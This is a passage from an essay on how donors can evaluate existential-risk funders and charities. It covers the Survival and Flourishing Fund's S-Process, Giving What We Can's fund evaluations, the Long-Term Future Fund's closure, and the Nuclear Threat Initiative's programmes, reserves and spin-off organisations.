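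The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes exact grant amounts but gives few reasons for them. It mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and CSER. It uses the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"), which is quite different from a committee vote.

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund first ask for a Speculation Grant, an early payment that can arrive before the main round ends. The fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who receive one. People called recommenders then estimate how much good each further dollar would do at each charity, and they revise these figures as they discuss the applications. Tallinn rates the recommenders in a similar way, and his ratings determine how much money each of them directs. Everyone then takes turns giving to whichever charity they now value most (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). Tallinn can make final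 adjustments.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and lets Ana direct twice as much of it as Ben. Ana and Ben are considering a research group and a policy group, and they rate each successive $100,000 as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on the research group | 10 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ana on the policy group | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben on the research group | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
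| Ben on the policy group | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Ana takes two turns for each of Ben's, and each turn moves $100,000.

| Turn | Recommender | Rating of the research group's next $100,000 | Rating of the policy group's next $100,000 | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 10 | 6 | Research group |
| 2 | Ana | 8 | 6 | Research group |
| 3 | Ben | 1 | 9 | Policy group |
| 4 | Ana | 4 | 5 | Policy group |
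| 5 | Ana | 4 | 2 | Research group |
| 6 | Ben | 0 | 5 | Policy group |

Each group ends up with $300,000. Ana switches to the policy group on the fourth turn because the research group already has the money she thinks it needs most. If the funder let Ben direct twice as much as Ana, the policy group would get $400,000 and the research group $200,000.

Ana could do slightly better by lying. If she rated the policy group at zero, all four of her turns would go to the research group, and Ben would have to fund the policy group alone. The total value of the grants would rise from 35 to 36 by her true ratings, but fall from 27 to 22 by Ben's. Mowshowitz admits that people can game the process somewhat, but says they can't do it without being obvious. Here, Ana would have to tell Ben that a group he rates highly is worth nothing.

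Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The software also created an imaginary thirteenth recommender by averaging everyone's ratings. The table gives a few results from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
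|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 | $144,000 | $2,035,000 |
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| ALLFED | $0 | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |

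A charity can do very well with strong support from a few people. MIRI got 97% of its money from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track and none from the imaginary average recommender. This helps unusual groups that a committee might reject, but it also means that one recommender's mistake can cost a lot of money. (Two of the Main Track's recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Since their track gave it only $46,000, their own ratings can't explain much of the total.)

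The size of grants depends as much on the funder's trust in the recommenders as on the charities' merits. The fund had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each, but the Freedom Track recommended about $14 million and the Fairness Track $1.8 million. Each track had three recommenders, so Tallinn presumably chose to defer to the Freedom group far more than to the Fairness group.

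The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $34.92 million from its 2025 round, above its estimate of $10 million to $20 million. It distributed about $2 million in the last quarter of 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. It estimates $20 million to $40 million for 2026 and planned to announce those results in the autumn.

Nearly $10 million of the 2025 money is in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. The pledge to MIRI was almost $1.4 million. As with the Singularity Institute's 2011 matching appeal, a donor whose gift is matched adds less than it seems if Tallinn would otherwise give the matching money to another good charity.

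Small donors can't easily take part in a round, but they can use the results. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the amounts that recommenders wanted charities to receive beyond what Tallinn gave. This is fairly direct evidence of room for more funding, which a list of past grants doesn't provide.

### Nine minutes per application

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, has been a recommender four times. In 2021 he found few great opportunities and had enough money for all the good ones. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications and "an embarrassment of riches", as he wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024). In 2025 he found still more good opportunities.

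In 2026 there were over 200 applications, even after the fund had removed those that failed to get an initial endorsement. Recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has always spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and already knew many of the applicants. He still felt "starved for time", and he thought the process was clearly breaking down because nobody could keep so many applications in mind. If the twelve recommenders of 2025 had each worked exactly 30 hours, they would have allocated about $97,000 per hour.

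A funding round does bring obscure groups to funders' attention. The 2025 grants went to 89 organisations, including Panoplia Laboratories ($60,000), the Singapore AI Safety Hub ($336,000) and the ILINA Program ($369,000), which few donors outside the field would come across. But a fund can only choose from the groups that apply. AI received 86% of the money and biosecurity 7%, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The published grants include none of the familiar nuclear-security organisations.

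Mowshowitz turned what he had learned into public lists. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) he gives each organisation a confidence level and a rough funding need, which is low if less than about $250,000 would cover it and high if the organisation could use more than about $2 million. A donor who looked only at the confidence level could give to a group that doesn't need the money. For example, Mowshowitz has high confidence in the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, but he lists its funding need as "None Right Now", partly because of its grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

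He warns readers that he couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applicants and that he gave most entries less attention than a large donation warrants. He also leaves out groups he thinks are poor choices and groups that asked not to be listed. Some good groups are missing only because he lacked time, so a donor can't infer anything from a group's absence. His first two entries are his own policy organisation and his own blog. His top choice other than himself is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, and he discloses long relationships with its staff and a seat on the board of its former parent organisation. As with ALLFED's model, the people who know a group best are often too close to it to judge it impartially.

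Mowshowitz mainly advises donors to fund people whose work they know personally. Large funders have probably already paid for the best of the visible projects, so those still looking for money include many that others have examined and turned down. If a donor knows that funders simply haven't heard of a project, its lack of funding is much less worrying. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, thinks most individuals would do better to give through a fund, for a similar reason. They mostly hear about groups with publicity staff, which tend to need the money least. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is thinking of donors with unusual knowledge, and Lundin concedes that such donors may find better projects than a fund would.

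Mowshowitz also objects to thinking only about the next dollar. Suppose two charities are each short by $200,000. One has funded its best programme and would use the money for something minor, while the other has left its best programme unfunded. A donor who thinks only about the next dollar will choose the second, and charities will learn to leave their best work unfunded. This drawback matters more for a large funder whose habits charities can study than for someone giving $500.

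In July 2026 he planned to publish a third edition soon, but none seems to have appeared by early October. By then he had also agreed to be an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the S-Process for many funders at once. Evaluators there can ignore fields they don't know, which should ease the shortage of time. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year can join as a funder. Evaluators take 2% of the money they direct and the platform takes 3%, so a funder who spends $100,000 pays about $5,000 in fees. The platform expects to recommend grants from its first round by about 23 October 2026.

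Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and started the platform, says he has helped distribute over $150 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and two other grantmakers. A donor who splits a gift among several such funds may therefore be relying on the same few people.

### Whether the grantmakers know how to make grants

One critic, who had built up the Center for AI Policy, checked the work histories of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. None of them appeared to have made grants at a traditional foundation. The critic thought this mattered because grantmakers in AI policy get too little feedback to learn the job by trial and error.

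The critic proposes a written scoring system. In an earlier job, the critic judged grants for homelessness services, where a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Applicants knew the rules in advance and could see everyone's scores afterwards. By contrast, the critic never learned what Open Philanthropy thought the Center for AI Policy should have achieved with $2 million, whether in bills edited, meetings with officials or mentions in the press. It is reasonable to want to know the target before hiring staff, though the critic has an obvious grievance because their own organisation depended on these funders.

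The critic sent a draft to the five funders and received several corrections, but didn't think any of them changed the main point. Other evidence partly answers that point. When Giving What We Can examined Longview, it found a standard form where grantmakers describe a project's theory of change, its risks, and whether someone else would have funded it. The form isn't a scoring system, and applicants don't see the answers, but grantmakers do have to write down their reasons. In the S-Process, recommenders have to write down numbers, but not reasons.

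Housing is also much easier to score than AI research. A flat is useful to the person who lives in it, but the critic concedes that citations are weak evidence that a paper helped to prevent a disaster. Awarding points for citations would encourage groups to pursue them. Mowshowitz thinks something like this already happens, because applicants who constantly have to justify themselves choose work that is easy to explain over better work. Sempere's objection to checklists applies here too, since the total score is useful only if the weights are well chosen.

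The critic would let a grantmaker overrule the points, as long as the grantmaker explained why. I think that version withstands most of the objections, because it would show applicants what a funder cares about without claiming that eight points are worth exactly twice as much as four. It would also let outsiders check whether a funder follows its own principles, but not whether those principles lower the risk. Experience at a traditional foundation wouldn't show that either.

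### How Giving What We Can evaluates the evaluators

Donors who can't judge charities usually can't judge grantmakers either. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more and to give effectively, tries to judge grantmakers for them. It investigates the organisations that recommend or fund charities, and recommends only those organisations it has decided to trust. It doesn't assess individual charities.

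*Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) describes how researchers asked each organisation for documents, then identified the few questions whose answers would change their decision. They showed the organisation those questions, investigated them, and shared their thinking as they went. Each evaluation took about ten researcher-days, or one week for two people, much of it spent on planning and correspondence.

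Giving What We Can examined two funds that work on global catastrophic risk. The Long-Term Future Fund made many small grants, mostly on AI in its later years. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund backed larger projects that were easier to explain to donors. Giving What We Can recommended both, and decided to split the money in its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them because it found no clear reason to prefer either. It thought the Long-Term Future Fund had good applicants and could use much more funding, but answered applicants too slowly and recorded too little of its reasoning. The fund's capacity had not kept up with a large increase in applications.

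Giving What We Can's reviewers had a conflict of interest over Longview's fund. Townsend (2023) explains in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* that Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it and written its publicity, which it stopped doing partway through the evaluation. The reviewers also had limited expertise in catastrophic risk and saw the full reasoning behind only some of the grants. They came across just one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then left unfunded. That is a serious gap, since a grantmaker's rejections show how high its standard is.

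Townsend also had to consider that many of the fund's grants replaced other people's money. Suppose a donor's $10,000 goes to a project that one of Longview's wealthy clients would otherwise have funded. The project gets the same amount either way, so the donor's real effect is whatever the client funds with the $10,000 instead. The reviewers therefore looked at Longview's other grants and at how it coordinates with other funders. They saw plenty of indirect evidence of coordination, but did not check detailed examples.

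Both recommendations were based partly on the fact that Giving What We Can knew of no clearly better option. It had looked closely at only two funds in this area, so this suggests only that a donor who chose either fund wasn't making an obvious mistake.

A fund can lack a recommendation for reasons unrelated to the quality of its grants. Giving What We Can used to recommend Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund because it trusted Founders Pledge as an evaluator. It removed the fund when it decided to recommend only funds whose evaluators it had investigated, because it hadn't investigated Founders Pledge. Giving What We Can's *Founders Pledge* contains no assessment of the grants' quality. Giving What We Can chose which evaluators to investigate first partly by where its donors already gave, and partly by asking 16 fundraising organisations which evaluations would help them. That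 makes sense for an organisation with little time, but it favours funds that donors already know.

### Two recommended funds close

Both of the recommended funds are closing in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $43,000 each. The total, just under $35 million, is roughly what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away in 2025 alone. Sempere rejected the Long-Term Future Fund as SoGive's benchmark because it spent only about an hour on each grant, though an hour may be enough for a $43,000 experiment.

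One of the managers explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that they closed the fund because other grantmakers had entered the field and the managers had other work they thought more valuable, not for lack of money or applicants. Some of the grants this manager liked best, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, created legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. The manager had begun to avoid considering some grants of this kind.

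The fund had about $3.7 million left. Three-quarters will go to existing applicants and other projects for the long-term future, much of it through Lightcone Commons. Habryka is also one of the fund's managers, so the platform waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that fees were the smaller problem. In such a small field, many grant recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people who choose them.

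The remaining quarter will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the old fund and will mostly make grants of less than $150,000. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, whereas the old fund relied mostly on people who made grants alongside other work. The manager who announced the closure still prefers part-time grantmakers, arguing that people who run organisations or do research notice good ideas that full-time grantmakers miss. Lundin points to the same organisation's Animal Welfare Fund, which hired a full-time leader and then raised much more money.

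Raising money doesn't show that the grants improved. A full-time team should at least answer applicants faster, since slow replies were one of the old fund's known weaknesses. Loïc Watine, who directs the group of funds that includes this one, came from Innovations for Poverty Action, where he led teams whose work included grantmaking. His background partly answers the complaint that nobody in the field has outside experience. The fund has promised quarterly reports on its grants and the reasons for them, starting before the end of 2026.

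Giving What We Can does not apply its old verdict to the new fund, because the managers and the scope have changed. It counts the roughly $1 million from the old fund as a good sign, since the old fund's managers could have granted that money themselves. The sign is weak, though, because the old fund's leader, Caleb Parikh, advises the new fund and naturally wants it to succeed.

To replace its recommendations, Giving What We Can approached eight evaluators in 2026. Only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which covers only nuclear weapons, was ready to be evaluated. Giving What We Can promises a result by December, with more evaluations early in 2027 (*Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). If the nuclear fund does well, the Risks and Resilience Fund may give it some of the donations received from October 2026 onward, and will hold the rest until the 2027 evaluations are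 finished. Donors who don't want to wait can give directly to the nuclear fund, the Transformative AI Fund or Founders Pledge's fund, none of which Giving What We Can has yet evaluated.

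## The Nuclear Threat Initiative, its reserves and the bodies it founded

Donors can also skip the funds and give directly to a nuclear organisation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), whose affiliates Multifoliaterose planned to investigate in 2011, is an obvious candidate. Former United States senator Sam Nunn and media owner Ted Turner founded NTI in 2001, and Christine Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army, has run it since November 2025. NTI has influential directors and a record of persuading governments, but its reserves are so large that one evaluator has advised donors to give elsewhere.

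### Programmes and the fuel bank

NTI's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) breaks down its spending for the year as follows.

| Purpose | Spending in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $4.8 million |
| Communications and public education | $4.1 million |
| Management | $4.1 million |
| Nuclear policy | $3.6 million |
| Security of nuclear materials | $3.2 million |
| Fundraising | $1.6 million |
| AI and other new technology | $0.9 million |
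| Government relations and other programmes | $0.8 million |
| Total | $23.2 million |

Much of NTI's nuclear policy work promotes "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country checks its own arsenal for ways that someone could launch a weapon by accident, by mistake or without permission. NTI began asking the United States for such a review in 2020. Congress later ordered one, and the Pentagon finished it in 2024. NTI has since held workshops on these reviews with Indian, Pakistani and Chinese experts. In November 2025 the Chinese government published an arms control document that mentions preventing unauthorised or accidental launches, which NTI considers a sign of progress. Nobody has shown how much NTI's pressure contributed to the American review.

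NTI also campaigns in public. When some former officials called for the United States to resume explosive nuclear tests, NTI paid for a poll in Nevada, where any tests would take place, and found that 73% of residents opposed testing. It then organised businesses, unions and conservation groups, and in 2025 the state legislature unanimously passed a resolution against testing. The resolution only urges the federal government to keep its moratorium, so its effect depends on whether a president would be concerned about losing votes in Nevada.

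In an older project, NTI helped the International Atomic Energy Agency set up a bank of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. The bank holds low-enriched uranium, which can run a power station but can't make a bomb. A country that can draw on the bank when its usual supplier fails has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also produce uranium for weapons. Warren Buffett provided a large part of the money.

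The biosecurity team works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, strengthening the treaty that bans biological weapons, and the danger that AI could help someone design a virus. In 2025 it took American experts to China to discuss these subjects at the first such in-person meeting since 2018.

### Endorsements of the biosecurity work

Existential risk funders endorse NTI most strongly for its biosecurity work. Open Philanthropy had granted the biosecurity programme more than $20.4 million by July 2022 and, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, was still among NTI's donors in 2025. Founders Pledge's *Existential risk summary*, last updated in 2019, recommends NTI's biosecurity programmes as one of five places to give. These endorsements overlap because Founders Pledge drew on Open Philanthropy's research. Founders Pledge also disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy.

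Ord's guesses help explain why the endorsements don't extend to the nuclear work. On his figures, cutting pandemic risk by a given proportion removes about 33 times as much existential risk as cutting the risk from nuclear war by the same proportion.

Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at only 1 in 1,000. Joan Rohlfing, then NTI's president, told the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2021 that the chance of a catastrophic nuclear event was about 0.5% in an average year. She stressed that this was a judgement call, and that the chance might be ten times higher with Russian forces gathering on Ukraine's border. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one such event in a century is about 39%. Her estimate and Ord's can both be right if only about 1 in 400 centuries with such an event ends in existential catastrophe. In that case, a donor who gives only to reduce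 existential risk would put very little weight on most of the harm that NTI tries to prevent.

A few days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Young (2022) pointed out in *Why aren't EA funders funding the NTI?* that nuclear security had just lost its biggest funder and that prominent effective altruists were recommending NTI. One of them, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd, replied that he had only meant NTI was a reasonable choice for people who wanted to support nuclear security. He thought it plausible that a donation to NTI was 1% to 10% as effective as one to the Long-Term Future Fund, though still better than one to about 99% of charities.

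Sempere's midpoint for the AI safety community is $57 million per basis point. If that fund's grants cost the same, Todd's guess puts NTI at $570 million to $5.7 billion per basis point, a range that includes the $3 billion at which Sempere would turn a charity down. Todd was writing a quick forum comment and didn't say how much of the gap came from nuclear security as a cause and how much from NTI. Another commenter asked him this, and the answer would have helped anyone compare NTI with other nuclear groups.

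### SoGive's "too rich" rating

SoGive tests a charity's room for more funding by asking how long it could carry on without cuts if all its income suddenly stopped. If the answer is more than 18 months, SoGive normally rates the charity "too rich". The test counts only unrestricted money, which the charity can spend on anything, and excludes money the charity has plans for, even if it is free to change them. SoGive, which has looked briefly at hundreds of charities or more, says that most of those with a reserves policy aim to hold three or six months of spending.

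In 2023 SoGive applied the test to NTI, using NTI's tax filing for 2021. NTI had about $85 million of net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) and spent around $20 million a year, so its reserves would have lasted more than four years. To pass, it needed less than $30 million. NTI had told SoGive in writing that its policy was to hold three to five years of spending, purely in case fundraising failed. American tax filings can be hard to interpret, so SoGive was then only about 75% confident that NTI's reserves were that large.

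SoGive and NTI discussed this in a call on 23 May 2023. NTI sent only fundraising staff, who warned that their superiors might disagree with what they said. When SoGive asked about the reserves, they first said NTI had budgeted cautiously for the fuel bank and had kept the leftover money because Buffett thought highly of NTI. They also said nuclear risk was unusually high, funding for the field was falling, and NTI had spent more than it raised in the previous year. They agreed that NTI could spend down its reserves, but mentioned no plan to do so and wouldn't share a forecast.

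SoGive's confidence rose to about 90%, which is a move from odds of 3:1 to 9:1. This implies that NTI's behaviour was three times as likely if its reserves were large as if they weren't, which seems a little too high. NTI might have been just as unhelpful with modest reserves, because it felt "betrayed" by a 2020 SoGive article about it (which was favourable, but published without enough warning) and had cooled towards effective altruism after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's main donors. The written statement of NTI's policy was much better evidence than the call.

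The fuel bank explanation is more damaging. A reserve should be sized to the risk of losing income, and money left over from a finished project would match that risk only by chance. SoGive also reasonably argued that NTI has more reason to spend its money now if nuclear risk is high and other funders are leaving.

### NTI's reply and the objections

NTI saw a draft but didn't correct it. In a statement posted under the article, it said the draft contained so many errors and misunderstandings that going through them line by line "would not be productive". Several readers were annoyed and asked it to name at least a few of the errors. NTI's main argument was that existential threats take decades to reduce, and that an organisation with a strong balance sheet can keep up the effort for longer than a smaller one. This is a good argument for holding some reserves, but it doesn't explain why three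 to five years is the right amount when most charities manage with much less.

Commenters made better arguments on NTI's behalf. Senior people with families may refuse to move for a job at an organisation that could run out of money within a year. The loss of the field's biggest funder also made fundraising riskier for everyone. SoGive itself lists dependence on a few donors as a reason to hold more reserves, and NTI seems to depend on a few. According to Grantable's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*, the Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation gave NTI $21 million between 2020 and 2022. That is about half of the contributions NTI reported for those years, although the two sets of records may date the same payments to different years. But SoGive suggests a target of about 12 months of reserves even for a charity in an unfavourable position.

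Another commenter doubted that high reserves waste much of a donation. Suppose a charity spends a quarter of its reserves every year and earns 5% on the rest. A gift of $1 then adds 25 cents of spending in the first year, 20 in the second, 16 in the third and 12 in the fourth. That comes to about 72 cents within four years, and with interest the total eventually reaches $1.18. The only loss is the delay, which matters if work done this year is worth far more than work done later.

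The calculation is correct for a charity that spends more whenever its balance grows. NTI hasn't behaved like that. Its balance peaked at the end of 2020, and its spending then fell for three years in a row. If its managers set the budget without much regard to the balance, an extra dollar could go unspent for a very long time.

The policy also makes growth expensive. To spend another $1 million every year and keep four years of spending in reserve, NTI has to raise an extra $4 million to set aside. The same commenters agreed that this cost disappears once a charity stops growing, because new income can then pay for new work while the old reserve stays in place.

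The weakest part of SoGive's test is its exemption for money a charity has a plan for. One reader pointed out that NTI could write a non-binding four-year plan and stop being "too rich" without spending any more. SoGive answered that charities hadn't abused the exemption so far. Because the rule is so lenient, it's harder to excuse NTI for not offering a plan when SoGive asked.

### The reserves since 2021

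ProPublica's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc* collects the tax filings for each year. The last column below divides net assets by that year's spending.

| Year | Spending | Net assets at year end | Years of spending held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.2 million | $25.4 million | 1.9 |
| 2017 | $14.9 million | $49.7 million | 3.3 |
| 2018 | $19.3 million | $61.6 million | 3.2 |
| 2019 | $24.6 million | $78.7 million | 3.2 |
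| 2020 | $23.1 million | $94.6 million | 4.1 |
| 2021 | $21.7 million | $85.2 million | 3.9 |
| 2022 | $19.5 million | $79.2 million | 4.1 |
| 2023 | $19.0 million | $81.3 million | 4.3 |
| 2024 | $26.1 million | $76.4 million | 2.9 |

At the end of 2024, NTI's net assets covered just under three years of spending, slightly below its stated minimum but nearly twice SoGive's limit. Spending fell to $23.2 million in 2025. If net assets stayed the same, they would now cover about 3.3 years, but NTI's *Financials* lists no tax filing for any year after 2024.

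NTI's fundraisers were right that it had been drawing on its reserves. It spent more than it took in during 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024, and its net assets fell by $18 million in the four years after their peak. At that pace, its reserves would take about eight more years to fall to 18 months of spending, so the excess is unlikely to disappear soon.

Leftover money from the fuel bank probably doesn't account for the whole balance. Between 2017 and 2019 NTI's income exceeded its spending by $53 million. Some of that surplus may be multi-year pledges, which American accounting rules generally require a charity to record in full when it receives the pledge. NTI would then show a large surplus at first and deficits later, even if it spent every instalment on time.

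The main reason for caution about all these ratios is that net assets include money NTI can use only for a particular purpose or in a particular year, which SoGive's test excludes. NTI would have passed at the end of 2024 only if about $37 million, nearly half of its net assets, was restricted or had a plan attached. That is possible for an organisation with large project grants. But NTI told SoGive that it keeps three to five years of spending purely as a backup, and if that is right, it fails the test.

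NTI is still asking for general support. For its 25th anniversary, it is launching a "Visionary Fund" to help it act quickly and take up new opportunities. A donor might fairly ask why it can't already do that with its $76 million.

### Why the size and terms of a gift matter

A $500 donation with no conditions goes into NTI's general funds and, unless it changes a budget decision, will most likely just add $500 to its reserves. But a $500,000 grant for a project that NTI would not otherwise have done makes that project happen. SoGive accepts this distinction and says it might disregard its "too rich" rating for a large restricted gift.

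Restricting a gift to one project doesn't always keep it from adding to reserves. If NTI had already planned to spend $500,000 on the project, it can spend the gift instead and keep its own money. Someone considering a large gift should ask whether the project is already in the budget, and what NTI would do without the gift. Open Philanthropy could ask that when it funded the biosecurity programme, but most people who give $500 can't. SoGive couldn't get a forecast even when it had a possible six-figure grant to offer.

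SoGive's confidence in its advice not to donate to NTI depends on how donors should decide. It is about 95% sure if donors should follow the rule they would want everyone to follow, since NTI would have to use its reserves if all its donors withheld donations. It is only about 65% sure if donors should consider just the results of their own choice, because one small donor who quietly gives elsewhere won't change NTI's policy. SoGive therefore asks people who withhold donations to tell NTI how much they would have given, and why. The 65% seems low for small donors who have a good alternative, because a charity that is short of money can use their $500 this year whether or not they influence NTI.

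### Whether disarmament work could backfire

A gift that pays for new work could still do harm. Around the time of the 2011 dispute, a LessWrong commenter argued that the expected value of donating to NTI was zero, because nobody could say whether it made nuclear war more or less likely. Smaller arsenals might convince a leader that a first strike could succeed, and so start the war that campaigners wanted to prevent. The high stakes didn't change the result, since they increased the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

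Someone replied that a chance of backfiring reduces a project's value but rarely cancels it, much as Multifoliaterose argued about preventing nuclear war. If a project has a 0.2% chance of averting extinction, it would need a 0.198% chance of causing extinction to lose 99% of its value. They called it "quite a stretch" to believe that NTI's chances were that close. The commenter answered that people can't estimate either chance well enough to know which is larger.

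Both treated all of NTI's work alike, but the danger of a failed deterrent applies to some of it much more than the rest. Deterrence depends on an enemy's belief that a country would strike back after an attack. A fail-safe review aims to stop launches that nobody intended. That could make an attack more attractive only if the new safeguards slowed down a deliberate response, which the officials who run these reviews have strong reason to avoid.

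The effect of cutting the number of weapons is harder to judge because it depends on how many a country starts with. Founders Pledge cites 2018 figures of about 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, with 1,400 deployed. Suppose a surprise attack could destroy 90% of the deployed warheads. A country with 1,400 would have 140 left, enough to destroy the attacker's cities. A country with 50 would have five left, and a reckless leader might risk retaliation on that scale. Founders Pledge argues that both arsenals are far larger than deterrence requires, so the first large cuts could be fairly safe even if the last ones weren't.

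Rohlfing took a similar view. She wanted the United States to keep nuclear forces for as long as other states had them, but only the minimum needed to deter a nuclear attack. She also wanted it to make further cuts by agreement with Russia and later with other countries. She still ultimately wanted a world in which nobody is allowed to possess the weapons, and the commenter's worry applies most strongly there, because a state that secretly kept ten warheads would have an enormous advantage. NTI has worked for ten years on part of this problem with the US State Department and other governments, in a partnership of 30 countries that develops ways to verify that a state has dismantled its warheads.

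The commenter also feared that NTI would discourage nuclear power and so make global warming worse. NTI now promotes nuclear power. With two partner organisations, it runs the Nuclear Scaling Initiative, which helps buyers order reactors in bulk and compares 35 designs for them. However, more reactors in more countries could spread the skills and materials for making weapons. NTI tries to limit this risk by including security in its comparison and by opposing the reprocessing of spent fuel, which separates plutonium that can be used in bombs.

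Donors can work out how much the objection would raise the price of each basis point. Nuclear policy and communications together took a third of NTI's spending in 2025. If that third achieved nothing on balance and every other dollar was equally valuable, the price would rise by half, which is small next to the tenfold range in Todd's guess. But if that third did as much harm as an equal sum did good elsewhere, only a third of the total benefit would be left and the price would triple. A large donor who finds this likely can restrict a gift to biosecurity.

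### The bodies that NTI started

NTI has several affiliates because it starts organisations, runs them for a while and then makes them independent. NTI's *2024 Impact Report* (2025) describes this as its model for lasting change. The table lists the main affiliates, along with CORDS, a disease-surveillance network that NTI helped to start.

| Body | Origin | Work | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
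| World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) | NTI set it up in 2008 | Spreads good security practice among nuclear sites | Theft, sabotage and terrorism |
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | NTI created it in 2022 and launched it in 2024 | Provides tools and standards for screening DNA orders | Engineered pandemics |
| CORDS | NTI helped to start it | Links regional networks that share news of outbreaks | Ordinary epidemics |
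| Younger Generation Leadership Network | NTI and partners launched it in 2014 | Keeps younger Russians, Ukrainians and Westerners in contact | War between Russia and the West |

IBBIS has the clearest connection to existential risk. Its work closely resembles that of the invented charity that campaigned for a DNA-screening law. NTI and IBBIS launched a free program called the Common Mechanism, which compares each DNA order with databases of harmless and dangerous sequences. Rohlfing explained, while NTI was still developing the program, that it uses statistical models to recognise families of related sequences, so an attacker can't easily hide a dangerous gene by changing a few letters. The plan at that time was for the program to tell the supplier which organism the sequence came from, what it might do, and whether to go ahead with the order.

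NTI worked on this for more than five years, and by early 2025 several companies had adopted or were adopting the program. Adoption is an intermediate output, and its value depends on how many suppliers have not adopted the program, because an attacker whose order one company refuses can try another. The program would therefore achieve much more alongside a law that made every supplier screen orders, and such a law would be easier to pass if suppliers could comply for free. Given Ord's guess at the risk from engineered pandemics, a $100,000 gift to IBBIS would meet Sempere's $5.4 million threshold if it reduced that risk by one part in 18,000. The same gift to a group that works only on nuclear war would have to reduce the risk from nuclear war by one part in 540.

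NTI's *2023 Impact Report* (2024) says NTI built IBBIS as an independent organisation to work with governments, companies and scientists, and launched it at the Munich Security Conference. IBBIS now has its headquarters in Geneva. A gift to NTI may no longer reach IBBIS, so a donor who wants to support IBBIS should approach it directly.

WINS is much older, and in 2024 it also took over NTI's Cyber-Nuclear Forum, where people who protect nuclear sites from hackers share what they have learned. Its work could prevent a terrible attack, but such an attack would lead to extinction only through a long chain of events. Suppose there is a 5% chance that terrorists explode a nuclear weapon this century, a 2% chance that this sets off a war between nuclear states, and a 1% chance that the war ends in existential catastrophe. Multiplying these invented figures gives a risk of 0.1 basis points. Even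 if WINS could remove that risk completely, a donor who used the threshold of $5.4 million per basis point would fund it enthusiastically only up to $540,000. A donor who also wanted to save the people the bomb itself would kill would pay far more.

The case for CORDS is similar. Better warning of outbreaks saves lives in ordinary epidemics, which may justify the cost on its own. It would also help against an engineered virus, but only if the network noticed the virus early and governments could still contain it. Surveillance designed for familiar diseases might miss a virus that spreads silently for weeks.

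The Younger Generation Leadership Network aims to prevent a war that could be existential. It has 150 members from 40 countries and has kept Russians and Ukrainians in the same group throughout the war in Ukraine. Its members may hold high office one day, and a phone call between two who trust each other could matter in a crisis, but nobody can say how likely that is. The European Leadership Network houses it and NTI still supports it, so it is hard to tell what a separate donation would add.

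Multifoliaterose could have found WINS in 2011, but the strongest candidate on the list didn't exist yet. NTI's two latest impact reports don't include these organisations' budgets or whether they accept small gifts. NTI's own biosecurity spending fell from $8.5 million in 2024 to $4.8 million in 2025, after IBBIS had left, but this is a weak clue about IBBIS's finances because other projects may explain the fall. NTI's $76 million doesn't show that its former projects are well funded, because newly independent organisations usually have to raise their own money. Before giving, a donor should ask IBBIS or WINS what it spends in a year, how many months of spending it holds in reserve, and what it has had to leave undone.

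## Finding organisations that few donors know

Donors can find WINS and IBBIS by reading NTI's reports, but most small organisations have no well-known parent organisation through which donors can find them. The nuclear field is a good place to learn how to look for them, because several funders have surveyed it, published their grants and explained their choices.

### GiveWell's two surveys

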